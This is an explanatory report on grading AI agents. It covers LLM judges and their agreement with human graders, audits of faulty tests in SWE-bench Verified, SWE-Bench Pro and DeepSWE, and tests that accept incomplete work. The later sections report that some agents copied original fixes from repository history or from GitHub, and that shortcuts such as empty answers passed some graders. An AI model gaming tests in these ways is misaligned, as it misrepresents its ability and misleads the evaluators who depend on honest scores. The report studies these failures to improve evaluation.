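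Finally, the study covers one employer, Epoch AI, which chose the tasks and set the standard for them. Epoch AI cares a great deal about clear charts and well-designed experiments. A law firm or a hospital would set different tasks and object to different faults, and might rank the two models differently.

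## The case for LLM judges

Expert reviewers can spot faults that no test would catch, but they are slow. Supporters of LLM judges argue that a language model can apply the same written criteria to open-ended work, cheaply enough for evaluators to grade every trial.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both the cost of an LLM judge and its agreement with human graders. The benchmark divides 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, such as adding a bar chart to a spreadsheet. People spent more than 5,000 hours labelling one trial of each task, step by step. The researchers estimate that running their best LLM judge over the same trials cost about $250, or 82 cents per task. Its verdicts on whether the agent had completed a subgoal matched the human labels 94.1% of the time. They then used the judge to score 14 models, which would have taken human graders roughly 70,000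 hours at the same level of detail, assuming trials of similar length. The original human labels were still needed to establish how far the judge could be trusted.

### Reading the whole transcript

A state check sees only how a trial ended, but a judge can read everything that led up to it. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, a benchmark of 320 tasks in areas such as finance, law and travel, include one where the user asks an agent to delete every to-do item with "Test" in its title. The agent should list the matching items and get the user's confirmation before it deletes anything. As with returns in τ-bench, the final state would not show whether it had done so. A script could search the transcript for a confirmation, but there are countless ways to phrase one, and language models are much better than scripts at recognising them. (One could argue that the user's request was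 permission enough, but that is an objection to the criterion, not to the judge.)

ClawTrack also uses an LLM judge to score each turn of a trial. The judge gives marks from 0 to 1 for goal alignment (g), efficiency (e), use of information (i) and verification of results (v), which combine as follows:

turn score = g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

In one trial, an agent had to find a university paper and calculate the volume of a fish bag. It got the right answer and full marks for the outcome, but on its third turn it had fetched an irrelevant page. The judge gave that turn marks of 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, so the turn scored 0.3 × 0.22 = 0.066 and the average over six turns fell to 0.662. A developer trying to make the agent faster or more reliable would want to know about the detour, though an evaluator who cares only about the answer can ignore the lower average.

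In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) graded agents on tasks that involve acting on photographs and screenshots. They measured how closely the final records matched the expected ones, and separately had a judge assess the whole trial. Among trials whose records scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for similarity, the judge failed 52% of GPT-5.4's and 48% of Claude Opus 4.5's, usually for wrong information, missed instructions or unwanted side effects.

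These figures probably overstate what a judge adds to a good test. An answer with a misread name or an extra record can still pass on the similarity score, but it would fail an exact comparison like τ-bench's. Some of the judge's rejections were probably also mistakes, since it was stricter than human experts.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

The simplest design for agent work is a list of yes-or-no criteria. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, use one that works like this:

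1. The evaluator writes short "grading notes" for the task. Each describes one thing the agent should do, such as "Agent should enable Wifi".
2. A program gives the judge the task, one note and the transcript, including the agent's tool calls.
3. The judge decides whether the agent achieved what the note describes.
4. The program repeats the question several times and takes the majority answer.
5. The score is the share of notes that the agent achieved.

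Chong and colleagues replaced the database lookups and other custom checks in two existing benchmarks with grading notes. The same grader can then handle both airline bookings and phone settings without access to the environment. But a judge that cannot query the database has to rely on the transcript to determine what happened. Ma and colleagues therefore instruct their judge to trust tool results and database records but not the agent's own claims. This should keep the judge from accepting an agent's false claim that it made a booking.

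#### Making a criterion checkable

A judge can only be as consistent as its criteria allow. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents on requests that leave out important details, such as one for a dinner table tomorrow night somewhere nice and Japanese.

Two careful judges could easily disagree about the criterion "The agent made a suitable reservation", because "suitable" might refer to the food, the time, the price or the seats. iPrefBench avoids this by separating the action from the choices that depend on the user, and by fixing the right value for each choice in advance. Some values come from the user's past behaviour, and the agent can learn the others only by asking.

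Rewriting the vague criterion in this style gives something like the four criteria below. The agent in this trial never asked about the party size or the time, and accepted the app's suggestions.

| Checkable criterion | What the agent booked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The reservation is at a Japanese restaurant tomorrow evening | An izakaya (a Japanese pub) on the right date | Pass |
| It is for three people | Two people | Fail |
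| It is for 7:30 pm | 7:00 pm | Fail |
| It is for bar seating, the user's habit at such places | No seating preference | Fail |

The judge receives the phone's clock time, so it can work out which day "tomorrow" was. It is allowed to pass a criterion only if the transcript contains clear evidence that it was met. "Somewhere nice" is harder to define, and any criterion for it would still require some taste.

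A database query could also check all four rows, but someone would have to write it for this particular app. The judge can use screenshots to apply criteria like these across all 26 apps in the benchmark, without custom code for each.

Criteria can also have levels. In one ClawTrack task, a month-end sales reconciliation, the agent compares customer, bank and invoice records. To reach the top level for verification, it must check that the matched and unmatched transactions add up to the total. An agent that runs its code without inspecting the output gets a middling mark. ClawTrack has 12,541 rubric items, far more than its experts could write by hand. The experts wrote the rubrics for 40 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the rest from those examples, and people reviewed the drafts.

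#### Comparing with a reference, or with a rival

An evaluator can give the judge a reference answer. For the sales reconciliation, ClawTrack's reference lists two full matches, five exceptions and a total discrepancy of 2,929 yuan. The judge then doesn't have to solve the problem itself, and it can accept a report that presents the right figures in an unexpected layout, which string matching might reject. But it may mark down a valid solution because it differs from the reference, as an overly strict test would.

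In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two pieces of work, as GDPval's human graders do. This is useful when quality is easier to compare than to score. One judge evaluated in *JudgeBench* (2024) first writes its own answer to the question, then analyses both responses and gives a verdict. To score many models without comparing every pair, evaluators can match each one against the same baseline. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes a set of 500 difficult chatbot prompts that works this way. The resulting score, like a GDPval win rate, measures a model's quality only relative to the work it was compared with.

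*Replacing Judges with Juries* also proposes a panel of different models instead of a single judge, for the same reason evaluators use several human reviewers. Asking one model the same question three times, as in the grading-note method, removes some random variation but doesn't correct mistakes the model makes every time. Models from different companies are more likely to make different mistakes, although similar training data may still lead them to share some.

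#### Judges that can investigate

In all of these designs, the judge receives only what the evaluator gives it. That may not be enough when an agent has produced a folder of code, spreadsheets and images. An *agent judge* can use tools to inspect the files itself. Given one requirement, it searches the folder for relevant files and opens them. If it has a command line, it can also run the program before giving a verdict.

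An agent acting as the judge might have discovered the crude 3D model behind GPT-5.5's attractive picture of a bathroom. But it costs more than a single request to a model, and it may look at different evidence each time it runs. Like any other agent, it can also overlook a file or misread an error message. Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench uses a similar design, in which an agent writes tests for each submission.

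### From chatbot answers to research code

LLM judges first became popular for grading chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested them against the preferences of 58 experts and thousands of members of the public. Strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. This suggested that a model could stand in for a human reviewer even on questions with no single right answer.

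Correcting for chance would make the figure less impressive, as Norman and colleagues later found with similar comparisons. The task was also much easier than grading an agent, because everything the judge needed was in two short conversations.

Agent-as-a-Judge, a framework from 2024, extended the idea to agents that develop software. For each requirement on a list, its judge looks for evidence in the files the developer agent produced.

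PaperBench followed in 2025. Its agents try to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, and each attempt can contain far too much code for a judge to assess at once. Each rubric is therefore a tree that divides the whole replication into smaller and smaller parts, until each item is small enough to pass or fail. The score for each branch is the weighted average of the items below it.

Suppose a small rubric has a branch for code with a weight of 2 and a branch for results with a weight of 1. If the agent passes half of the equally weighted code items and none of the results items, its score is

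(2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 3 = 0.33

Breaking up the work in this way helps the judge because it can grade one small item at a time. Whoever sets the weights still has to decide how much working code should count if the results are wrong.

PaperBench's developers also tested the judge itself by comparing its marks with human marks for the same work. They used the *F1 score*, which is high only if most of the judge's passes are correct and it passes most of the work that deserves to pass. Wang and colleagues followed their example and used *macro-F1*, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" labels, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer.

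### Agreement on agent tasks in 2026

By 2026, several benchmark developers had checked their judges against people on agent work. The samples and the units of comparison vary:

| Benchmark | What the judge decided | Sample | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPrefBench, Ning and colleagues | Whether the agent met each criterion | 100 trials | 95.7%, κ = 0.89 | Not measured |
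| ClawTrack, Wu and colleagues | Quality of a turn, on four scales | 200 scores from 50 turns | κ = 0.851 | κ = 0.874 |
| MM-ToolSandBox, Ma and colleagues | Whether the whole trial succeeded | 100 trials | 86%, κ = 0.709 | κ = 0.782 |
| OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues | Whether the agent completed each subgoal | 2,814 subgoals | 94.1% | 95.6% |

For iPrefBench, two people each labelled a different set of 50 trials. With about five criteria per trial, that gives roughly 500 verdicts to compare with the judge's, but it doesn't show how often the two people would have disagreed with each other. The judge agreed with them even more often on whether a whole task had succeeded (97.0%) than on individual criteria. That is plausible, because a trial that fails one criterion fails the task, so the judge can disagree with a person about the other criteria and still agree about the task.

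The ClawTrack sample is effectively smaller than its number of scores, because each turn contributes four scores and someone who misunderstands a turn may get several of them wrong. Still, 87% of the disagreements were minor, within one level on the scale.

MM-ToolSandBox has the lowest kappa in the table. Its judge gave a single verdict on each trial, and a trial passed only if it met five broad criteria, including accuracy and the absence of side effects. A majority of three experts passed 44 of the 100 trials, but the judge passed 34. It wrongly accepted 2 of the 56 bad trials and wrongly rejected 12 of the 44 good ones. Ma and colleagues preferred a strict judge and advise readers to treat their published success rates as lower bounds.

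Wang and colleagues don't report a kappa for their judge's verdicts on subgoals, but it would be around 0.87 if the judge marked subgoals as complete about as often as people did (65.3%).

The same judge did much worse on other questions about the same trials. Its macro-F1 was 61.9% on whether a subgoal was feasible at a given step, compared with 91.6% for a second human, and 74.7% on whether a step had made progress, compared with 94.1%. It judged only 5.1% of steps to be aimed at something infeasible, whereas people judged 15.3% to be. It is much harder to tell whether a menu option exists somewhere the agent hasn't looked than whether a file has been saved, which is usually visible on the screen. Human labellers also agreed less about feasibility than about completion, but the drop was far smaller for them.

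In all four studies, the judge had detailed, mostly task-specific criteria and worked in a fairly narrow domain, such as a simulated phone or a set of office applications. iPrefBench and ClawTrack also gave their judges information that the agents didn't have, such as the right party size or a task-specific rubric. This probably explains much of the agreement, although no study tested this by removing the detailed criteria.

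The results are therefore good evidence for using judges where someone has already defined success. They are weaker evidence that a judge can replace an expert on open-ended work, which the Center for AI Safety's judge could not do for the Remote Labor Index.

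## Why tests reject correct solutions, and whether this can be repaired

The flexibility of LLM judges would matter less if test writers could stop their tests from rejecting correct work. They have known about the problem for years. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatically generated graders, reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks in 2024 and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from the tasks that passed this screening. In 2026, OpenAI found that many of these 500 were still unfair, and later found the same fault in the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement.

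### Four ways to fail correct work

Hidden tests can reject a correct solution because they rely on a function name that the request never mentions. The task pylint-4551 gives an agent a user's request to change Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure, and the user wanted the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who originally handled the request wrote a new function, `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name. An agent's code can therefore draw the right diagrams and still fail, because Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file. OpenAI reports that many valid solutions fail this way.

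This is an *overly strict test*, one that enforces a detail the task never stated. Nobody who uses the diagrams would see the function's name, so the test could check the diagrams instead. Terminal-Bench had a similar fault, according to Anthropic: a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. Adding that location to the instructions would fix the problem.

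In sympy-18199, the tests cover more than the description. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` takes three numbers, a, n and p, and finds values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it misses the root x = 0 whenever a is a multiple of p, as with a = 17², n = 5 and p = 17. The pull request that fixed this also resolved two other issues with the function and extended it to values of p that are not prime. The task takes its description from one issue and its tests from the whole pull request. OpenAI often saw models fix the described bug correctly and then fail the tests for the other two issues.

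The SymPy task is *underspecified* and needs a different repair from the pylint task. Its tests check behaviour that a user could observe, so rewriting them would not help. Someone has to add the missing behaviour to the task description or delete the tests for it.

A task description can also contradict the grader. Anthropic mentions several tasks in a METR benchmark where the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instruction and stopped at the target failed, so they did worse than models that ignored it.

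CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of published research by running its code, matched answers too rigidly. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader was marking "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…", a difference of about 0.005%. Some task descriptions were also ambiguous, and some results depended on random numbers, so nobody could have reproduced them exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and used a less restrictive scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), the model scored 95%.

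Part of that 53-point gain came from the scaffold rather than from correcting grading errors, and Anthropic does not say how much. Developers also have a strong reason to look for unfair rejections when their model scores 42%, but little reason to look for unfair passes when it scores 95%. Repairs prompted by a disappointing score will therefore tend to raise scores, even if every repair is justified.

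The τ2-bench flight-booking task, which Opus 4.5 failed after using a loophole in the airline's policy, is harder to repair. The grader accepts any sequence of actions but requires a particular end state. A more tolerant comparison would have helped only if the task's author had thought of the loophole, and an author who had thought of it might well have closed it. The failure counts as a false rejection only if the task is meant to measure service to the customer rather than applying the policy as the airline intended.

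Zhang and colleagues tested the τ2-bench grader by adding something harmless, such as an extra lookup, to the reference solutions for 146 airline and banking tasks. The grader accepted every variant. This is good evidence that it does not reject solutions for harmless extra steps, but the method could not have exposed the loophole problem, because variants made this way always end in the expected state.

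### Tests that came with a fix

Tests from pull requests are often too strict because they validate one specific change instead of defining a standard that any implementation could meet, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Programmers add these tests to show that their change works and to stop anyone from breaking it later. They have just written the code, and reviewers can see it too, so it is normal for the tests to call a new helper function by name. Nobody is proposing a different fix, so the tests don't need to accept one.

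Issue descriptions cause a related problem because people write them to start a conversation, and the maintainers and contributors may settle the details over many later messages. The final code and its tests reflect those decisions, but the agent sees only the issue. Brand and Denain found one issue that proposed a kind of warning that the eventual fix did not use, and another that referred to a test patch the agent could not see.

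SWE-bench's builders used existing tests instead of writing their own, but then had to find out which ones were fair to a programmer who had never seen the original fix.

Some correct patches also fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. In the 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Epoch AI leaves out, the typical problem is a test that needs network access or a project that requires incompatible versions of other software.

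### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

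A review of 138 tasks found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). About 49 had overly strict tests, 26 had tests for functionality the description didn't mention, and 7 had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with. Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500. That is a minimum if the engineers were right, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Unfair tests are probably rarer among those, since o3 passed them reliably, but a model can pass an unfair test if it already knows the answer.

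GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django, a framework for building websites. The tests for a task like this mostly measure whether a model has seen the project's later history, and a model that hasn't can write equally good code and fail.

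By June 2026, scores had risen well above what these faults should have allowed. Claude Fable 5's 95.0% corresponds to about 25 failures in 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have remembered the solutions or guessed the missing details, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

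When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with longer and more realistic tasks. These also come from the history of real projects, and their tests do too. On the 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well, in three stages:

1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task. It flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
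2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the project's code, which helped them separate a real omission from something a programmer could work out from the code nearby. A researcher then made the final decision, and 200 tasks (27.4%) counted as broken.
3. In parallel, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before they consulted the filter's analysis. By their count, 249 tasks (34.1%) were broken.

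OpenAI summarises this as about 30% and has withdrawn its recommendation.

Some of these tasks have low-coverage tests, which let incomplete work pass rather than reject correct work. The other faults counted are overly strict tests, underspecified tasks and misleading instructions. Low coverage was the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. If each task is counted under its main fault, removing these leaves about 23% and 25%. So the agents and engineers nearly agreed on how many tasks are unfair to correct solutions, and disagreed mostly about tests that were too easy to pass.

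The engineers saw only flagged tasks, which makes their count hard to check. Reviewers may look harder for a fault when they know a filter has flagged the task, and none of the 286 had "not broken" as its most common verdict. The filter may also have missed broken tasks among the remaining 445. Including some unflagged tasks in the review would have helped with both problems. OpenAI also has an interest in how people see these benchmarks, since its models compete on them. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the audit to July 8, the same week that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol.

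#### Scoring 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

If no agent could pass a broken task, the maximum score on SWE-Bench Pro would be between 66% and 73%. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks and fails 144. Even if all its failures were on broken tasks, it passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the first review called broken, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers called broken.

Low-coverage tests explain some of this, because they are too easy to pass. They account for roughly 30 of the 200 tasks and 69 of the 249. Even excluding them, at least 26 passes by the first count, and 36 by the second, were on tasks with unfair tests or instructions.

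A model can pass an unfair test by luck or good guessing. If the hidden tests expect a certain function name, an agent that follows the project's naming conventions will sometimes choose it. Memorization may also help, although OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of it on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified.

Some agents looked up the original fix in SWE-Bench Pro's containers, which included each project's full version history. VentureBeat reports an analysis by Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, in which Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 did this in more than 12% of the trials reviewed. Copied fixes made up about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never copied the fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings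 because some models were copying solutions. OpenAI does not name the model that scored 80.3%, so readers can't tell from its account how much copying contributed to that score.

"Broken" in these audits therefore means that a task's tests may reject a correct solution, even if they accept others. Evaluators can look for false rejections among the broken tasks, but they cannot work out how many occurred from the share of tasks that are broken.

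### Why earlier estimates were lower

Before OpenAI's audits, the error rate of SWE-bench Verified looked modest. Brand and Denain estimated it at 5–10% in June 2025. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading submissions had solved, and found 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave about 6% of the benchmark, and also applying it to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved gave 10%.

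METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports an even lower figure. Its main analysis assumes that any patch that fails the tests is bad. To check this, METR had project maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, review 31 patches for 27 issues. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue.

| Review | Sample | Finding | Share of the 500 tasks |
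|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 of the 85 tasks that five leading submissions all failed | 14 invalid (35%) | 5–10%, by extrapolation |
| OpenAI | All 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 faulty (59.4%) | At least 16.4% |
| METR | 31 patches for 27 issues | A valid patch rejected on 1 issue (3.7%) | Does not estimate this |

The gap between Epoch AI's and OpenAI's figures comes mainly from the higher rate at which OpenAI's reviewers found faults. OpenAI's larger sample explains little of it. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks had been invalid, the total would have been 48, or just under 10% of the benchmark, which is the top of Brand and Denain's range.

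That higher rate may be partly because OpenAI had many more chances to notice a fault, since at least six engineers reviewed every task and a second team followed up anything that one of them flagged. Brand and Denain were deliberately strict, so leniency at Epoch AI does not seem to explain the difference. They rejected one task because its description mentioned a bug with negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes, which many programmers would consider a fair extension. Chance also plays some part, as 14 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of about 22% to 50%. Epoch AI now describes 5–10% as a previous estimate and labels the benchmark "Flawed".

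Brand and Denain, like OpenAI, asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, whereas METR asked whether they had actually rejected one. That happens only when an agent solves the problem correctly but in a way the tests don't allow. Many patches fail because they are wrong, and they would fail fair tests too.

METR also counted a rejection as false only if a maintainer would have been willing to merge the patch, so rejecting a patch that fixed the bug in an ugly way would not count. With only 27 issues, the true rate of false rejection could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 19%. False rejection was therefore probably not very common in the work METR sampled, but the sample is too small to tell whether 5% or 16% of the tasks are faulty.

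### Datacurve's comparison with DeepSWE

Datacurve tried to measure false rejections directly. When it released DeepSWE in May 2026, it published a comparison with SWE-Bench Pro. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran 10 model configurations three times on every task, for 900 trials per benchmark. An LLM judge then decided whether each patch solved the problem, and Datacurve compared the judge's verdicts with the test results.

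| | Tests passed work the judge called wrong | Tests failed work the judge called correct | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24.0% | 32.5% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

The 24% and 8.5% that VentureBeat reports for SWE-Bench Pro's tests must be shares of all the trials, because only then are they consistent with the 32% overall error rate it also reports. VentureBeat presents them as if the tests had rejected 24% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones, but the overall error rate would then be a weighted average of the two, somewhere between 8.5% and 24%.

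The tests' error rates are higher when calculated separately for correct and wrong solutions. If the tests passed half of the SWE-Bench Pro trials, then by the judge's reckoning 65.5% of trials were correct: the 50% that passed, minus the 8.5% wrongly accepted, plus the 24% wrongly rejected. The tests would then have rejected 37% of correct solutions (24 / 65.5) and accepted 25% of wrong ones (8.5 / 34.5).

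The pylint problem also occurred in a task where the original programmer had reorganised a private helper function. The agent put the same logic directly into the main code, which is a legitimate choice, but its solution failed because the tests tried to import something that existed only in the original fix.

#### How far to trust the comparison

Datacurve has a commercial interest in the result. It sells training data for coding models, and its audit compared its own new product with the leading competitor. At a conference in mid-2026, Datacurve engineer James Shi described DeepSWE as part of an effort to show that the company's data is good. But Datacurve published the tasks, the agents' transcripts and the grading software, so others could check its work.

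Using an LLM judge is a bigger problem for the exact numbers, because every mistake the judge made counts as a mistake by the tests. Datacurve's later technical report therefore calls the result a disagreement rate instead of an error rate. If the judge was too lenient, some of the 24% were incomplete patches that deserved to fail. But the same judge assessed both benchmarks, so general leniency should have produced many apparent false rejections on DeepSWE too. The judge could still have been biased only on SWE-Bench Pro, for example because its instructions are about twice as long, which gives a judge more requirements to overlook.

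The 900 trials also cover only 30 tasks, and a single bad test can affect all 30 trials of a task. Seven or eight tasks could therefore have produced nearly all of the false rejections on SWE-Bench Pro, and a different set of 30 tasks might have given a noticeably different figure. Still, the large gap between the benchmarks is believable, and OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about SWE-Bench Pro two months later in an audit that used a different method.

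The near-perfect figures for DeepSWE deserve more caution. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran all 113 reference solutions through their own tests. At first they all failed because Kim's machine lacked software that the grader needed. After Kim installed it, four still failed, even when run on their own. Kim could not tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests were *flaky* (sometimes passing and sometimes failing on the same code), or some outside software had changed since the release.

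If a reference solution fails, other correct solutions probably will too. Four such tasks are 3.5% of the benchmark, but Datacurve's audit could still have found a false rejection rate of 1.1%. A random sample of 30 tasks would miss all four about 29% of the time, and if a change in outside software caused the failures, they may have started after the audit.

Datacurve revised the benchmark within weeks. Its *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports removing flaky tests and fixing problems with changed software packages on some tasks, which fits what Kim found. Most scores moved by only a few points, although Gemini 3.5 Flash gained nine. When Zhang and colleagues later ran the reference solutions in their own environment, four did not get full marks and three gave inconsistent results. They treated all seven as possible faults in their setup and left them out of their audit.

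### What purpose-written tests can repair

Shi's talk illustrates DeepSWE's behavioural approach with two tests for `runHook`, a function that should run whatever code it receives. One test passes it code that finishes immediately. The other passes it code that takes 10 milliseconds and checks that `runHook` waits for it. Neither test restricts how an agent organises the inside of the function.

Even these tests have to call `runHook` by name and find it in a particular file, so the instructions need to state both. A behavioural test can't avoid such details altogether, but it can limit them to those another programmer would need to use the code. This is enough to prevent the failure in pylint-4551. An author who writes the description and the tests together is also much less likely to repeat the mistake in sympy-18199, where the two came from different places. A deliberately chosen tolerance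 would have accepted the answer "96.12".

But more detailed instructions leave the agent less to work out, and on a hard task, working out the details may be much of the skill that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Shi concedes that DeepSWE's prompts sometimes have to hint at a method, and suggests that adding an LLM judge could allow shorter prompts and a wider range of solutions.

An LLM judge would not necessarily reject fewer correct answers. Zhang and colleagues tested the judge used in MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, where it compares an agent's answer with a list of facts. The judge rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 of 500 tasks. Its instructions allowed numbers to be up to 5% off, but it rejected numbers 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted numbers 6% off on 40. A few lines of code could have applied the 5% rule without these errors.

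Purpose-written tests are also expensive. Datacurve relies on vetted programmers, many of them maintainers or core contributors of the projects involved, and has produced 113 tasks. SWE-bench collected about twenty times as many from existing pull requests.

Having a language model write the tests would be cheaper, but for now such tests again reject many correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent the task and its starting environment, but no reference solution, and had it write a grader. On 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, graders from their own system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. With seven standard coding agents, the figure was 30% to 42%, though some of those failures occurred because the agent never delivered a working grader. The best result, 52%, came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Zhang and colleagues' additions. All of these systems ran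 on GLM-5.2, and a stronger model might do better.

Even a careful test writer can't anticipate every correct solution, as the flight booking shows. Checking only what the task requires can reduce the risk of rejecting one, but a test that assumes very little about the solution can also miss many faults. Zhang and colleagues call DeepSWE's tests the strongest official ones they examined, yet they still found gaps. They removed one block of changes at a time from each reference solution and reran the tests. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions received full marks.

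## Whether passing the tests means the work is acceptable

Work can pass its tests and still be unacceptable for three reasons. The tests may check too little, as DeepSWE's did when they gave full marks to incomplete solutions. The agent may find a shortcut that passes the tests without doing the work. Or the work may have faults that no test measures. For example, code may run correctly but be written in a way that no other programmer would want to maintain. Better tests can catch more incomplete work and block more shortcuts, but people who put automated tests first still face the harder question of how much unacceptable work would get through.

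### Tests that check too little

The SWE-bench task seaborn-3010 was to make a charting library's `PolyFit` function handle missing data. The function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. The original test had low coverage and used only data with gaps in both x and y. An IBM agent's patch removed the gaps from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two were no longer the same length. The patch passed, but a user with a gap only in x would have got an error instead of a curve.

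Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, looked for faults like this in SWE-bench Verified and in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark:

1. GPT-4o read the issue, the original tests and the project's files, and chose where to add tests.
2. It wrote new tests, at an average cost of $1.60 per task.
3. A program ran the new tests on the human fix and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests.
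4. Where the human fix and an agent's patch gave different results, two people with experience in software testing decided whether the original tests had been inadequate.

Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. Of these, 26 were in SWE-bench Verified, even though developers had already screened that benchmark. Agents had passed those 26 tasks 584 times, and 92 of the passes (15.7%) were wrong. They also found a bug in the software that reads the test results, which garbled the names of some tests. Fixing it exposed another 79 wrong passes, nearly all on different patches from the first 92.

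The effect on scores was small. SWE-bench Verified had 169 wrong passes across 45 agents and 500 tasks, an average of less than one percentage point per agent. The leader, Amazon Q Developer, fell from 55.0% to 53.6%. But the method could examine only tasks that at least one agent had passed, and GPT-4o probably missed gaps that a stronger model would find.

A later project found far more wrongly accepted patches. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, describes how this 2026 project started from wrong patches and kept the new tests that exposed them. These tests rejected 19.71% of the patches that had previously passed, and the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some of those rejections may be mistakes, because tests chosen because they reject patches may also reject correct ones. The true rate of false acceptance on SWE-bench is therefore hard to determine,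 but Yu and colleagues' figure looks like a minimum.

Low coverage is particularly worrying in security work, where a patch can block the attacks in the test without fixing the underlying vulnerability. In *SecProbe* (2026), which tests agents on repairing software vulnerabilities, experts judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete. The real number may be higher, because the experts saw only patches whose two LLM ratings differed by more than 20 points out of 100.

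The 31-point overstatement that Zhu and colleagues found on KernelBench was also a problem of low coverage.

### Shortcuts

An agent takes a shortcut when it satisfies the grader without doing the task. In their 2025 study, Zhu and colleagues found several benchmarks that allowed this. In the simplest case, their agent returned empty responses and scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, did not fully isolate agents from the material used to grade them, so an agent could score 100% without completing any jobs. WebArena's scores were up to 5.2 points too high, partly because its LLM judge accepted empty answers on some tasks.

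The 38% and 100% figures measure what the graders would have let through, not how far published scores were inflated, since an agent that tries to do the job may never come across the flaw. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites, is better evidence of inflation. One of its checks looked for signs of a possible attack without confirming that one had happened, which raised measured performance by 32.5 points. Agents could also trigger another check without carrying out the attack it was meant to detect, and fixing this lowered success rates by 10%.

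Zhu and colleagues repaired both of CVE-Bench's faults as part of their study. Their findings on τ-bench, KernelBench and SWE-Lancer describe those benchmarks as they stood in 2025, and τ-bench now has a successor. Terminal-Bench's developers repaired version 2.0 and released it as 2.1. Yu and colleagues published stronger tests and a corrected leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI stopped using the benchmark.

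Evaluators can block a known shortcut by isolating the grader or tightening the check. They can also read the transcripts of successful trials. In its 2025 study, METR discovered this way that an agent had found the original human solutions on GitHub, and it excluded those runs.

### METR's first review

In that study, METR compared test results with its own review of the code. It took 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from Hypothesis. Each issue had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave the issues to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and graded its work with hidden tests from the original pull requests. The agent passed in 38% of runs.

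METR then chose one run per task at random and reviewed 15 of the resulting pull requests by hand. It judged that a maintainer could not merge any of them without substantial extra work.

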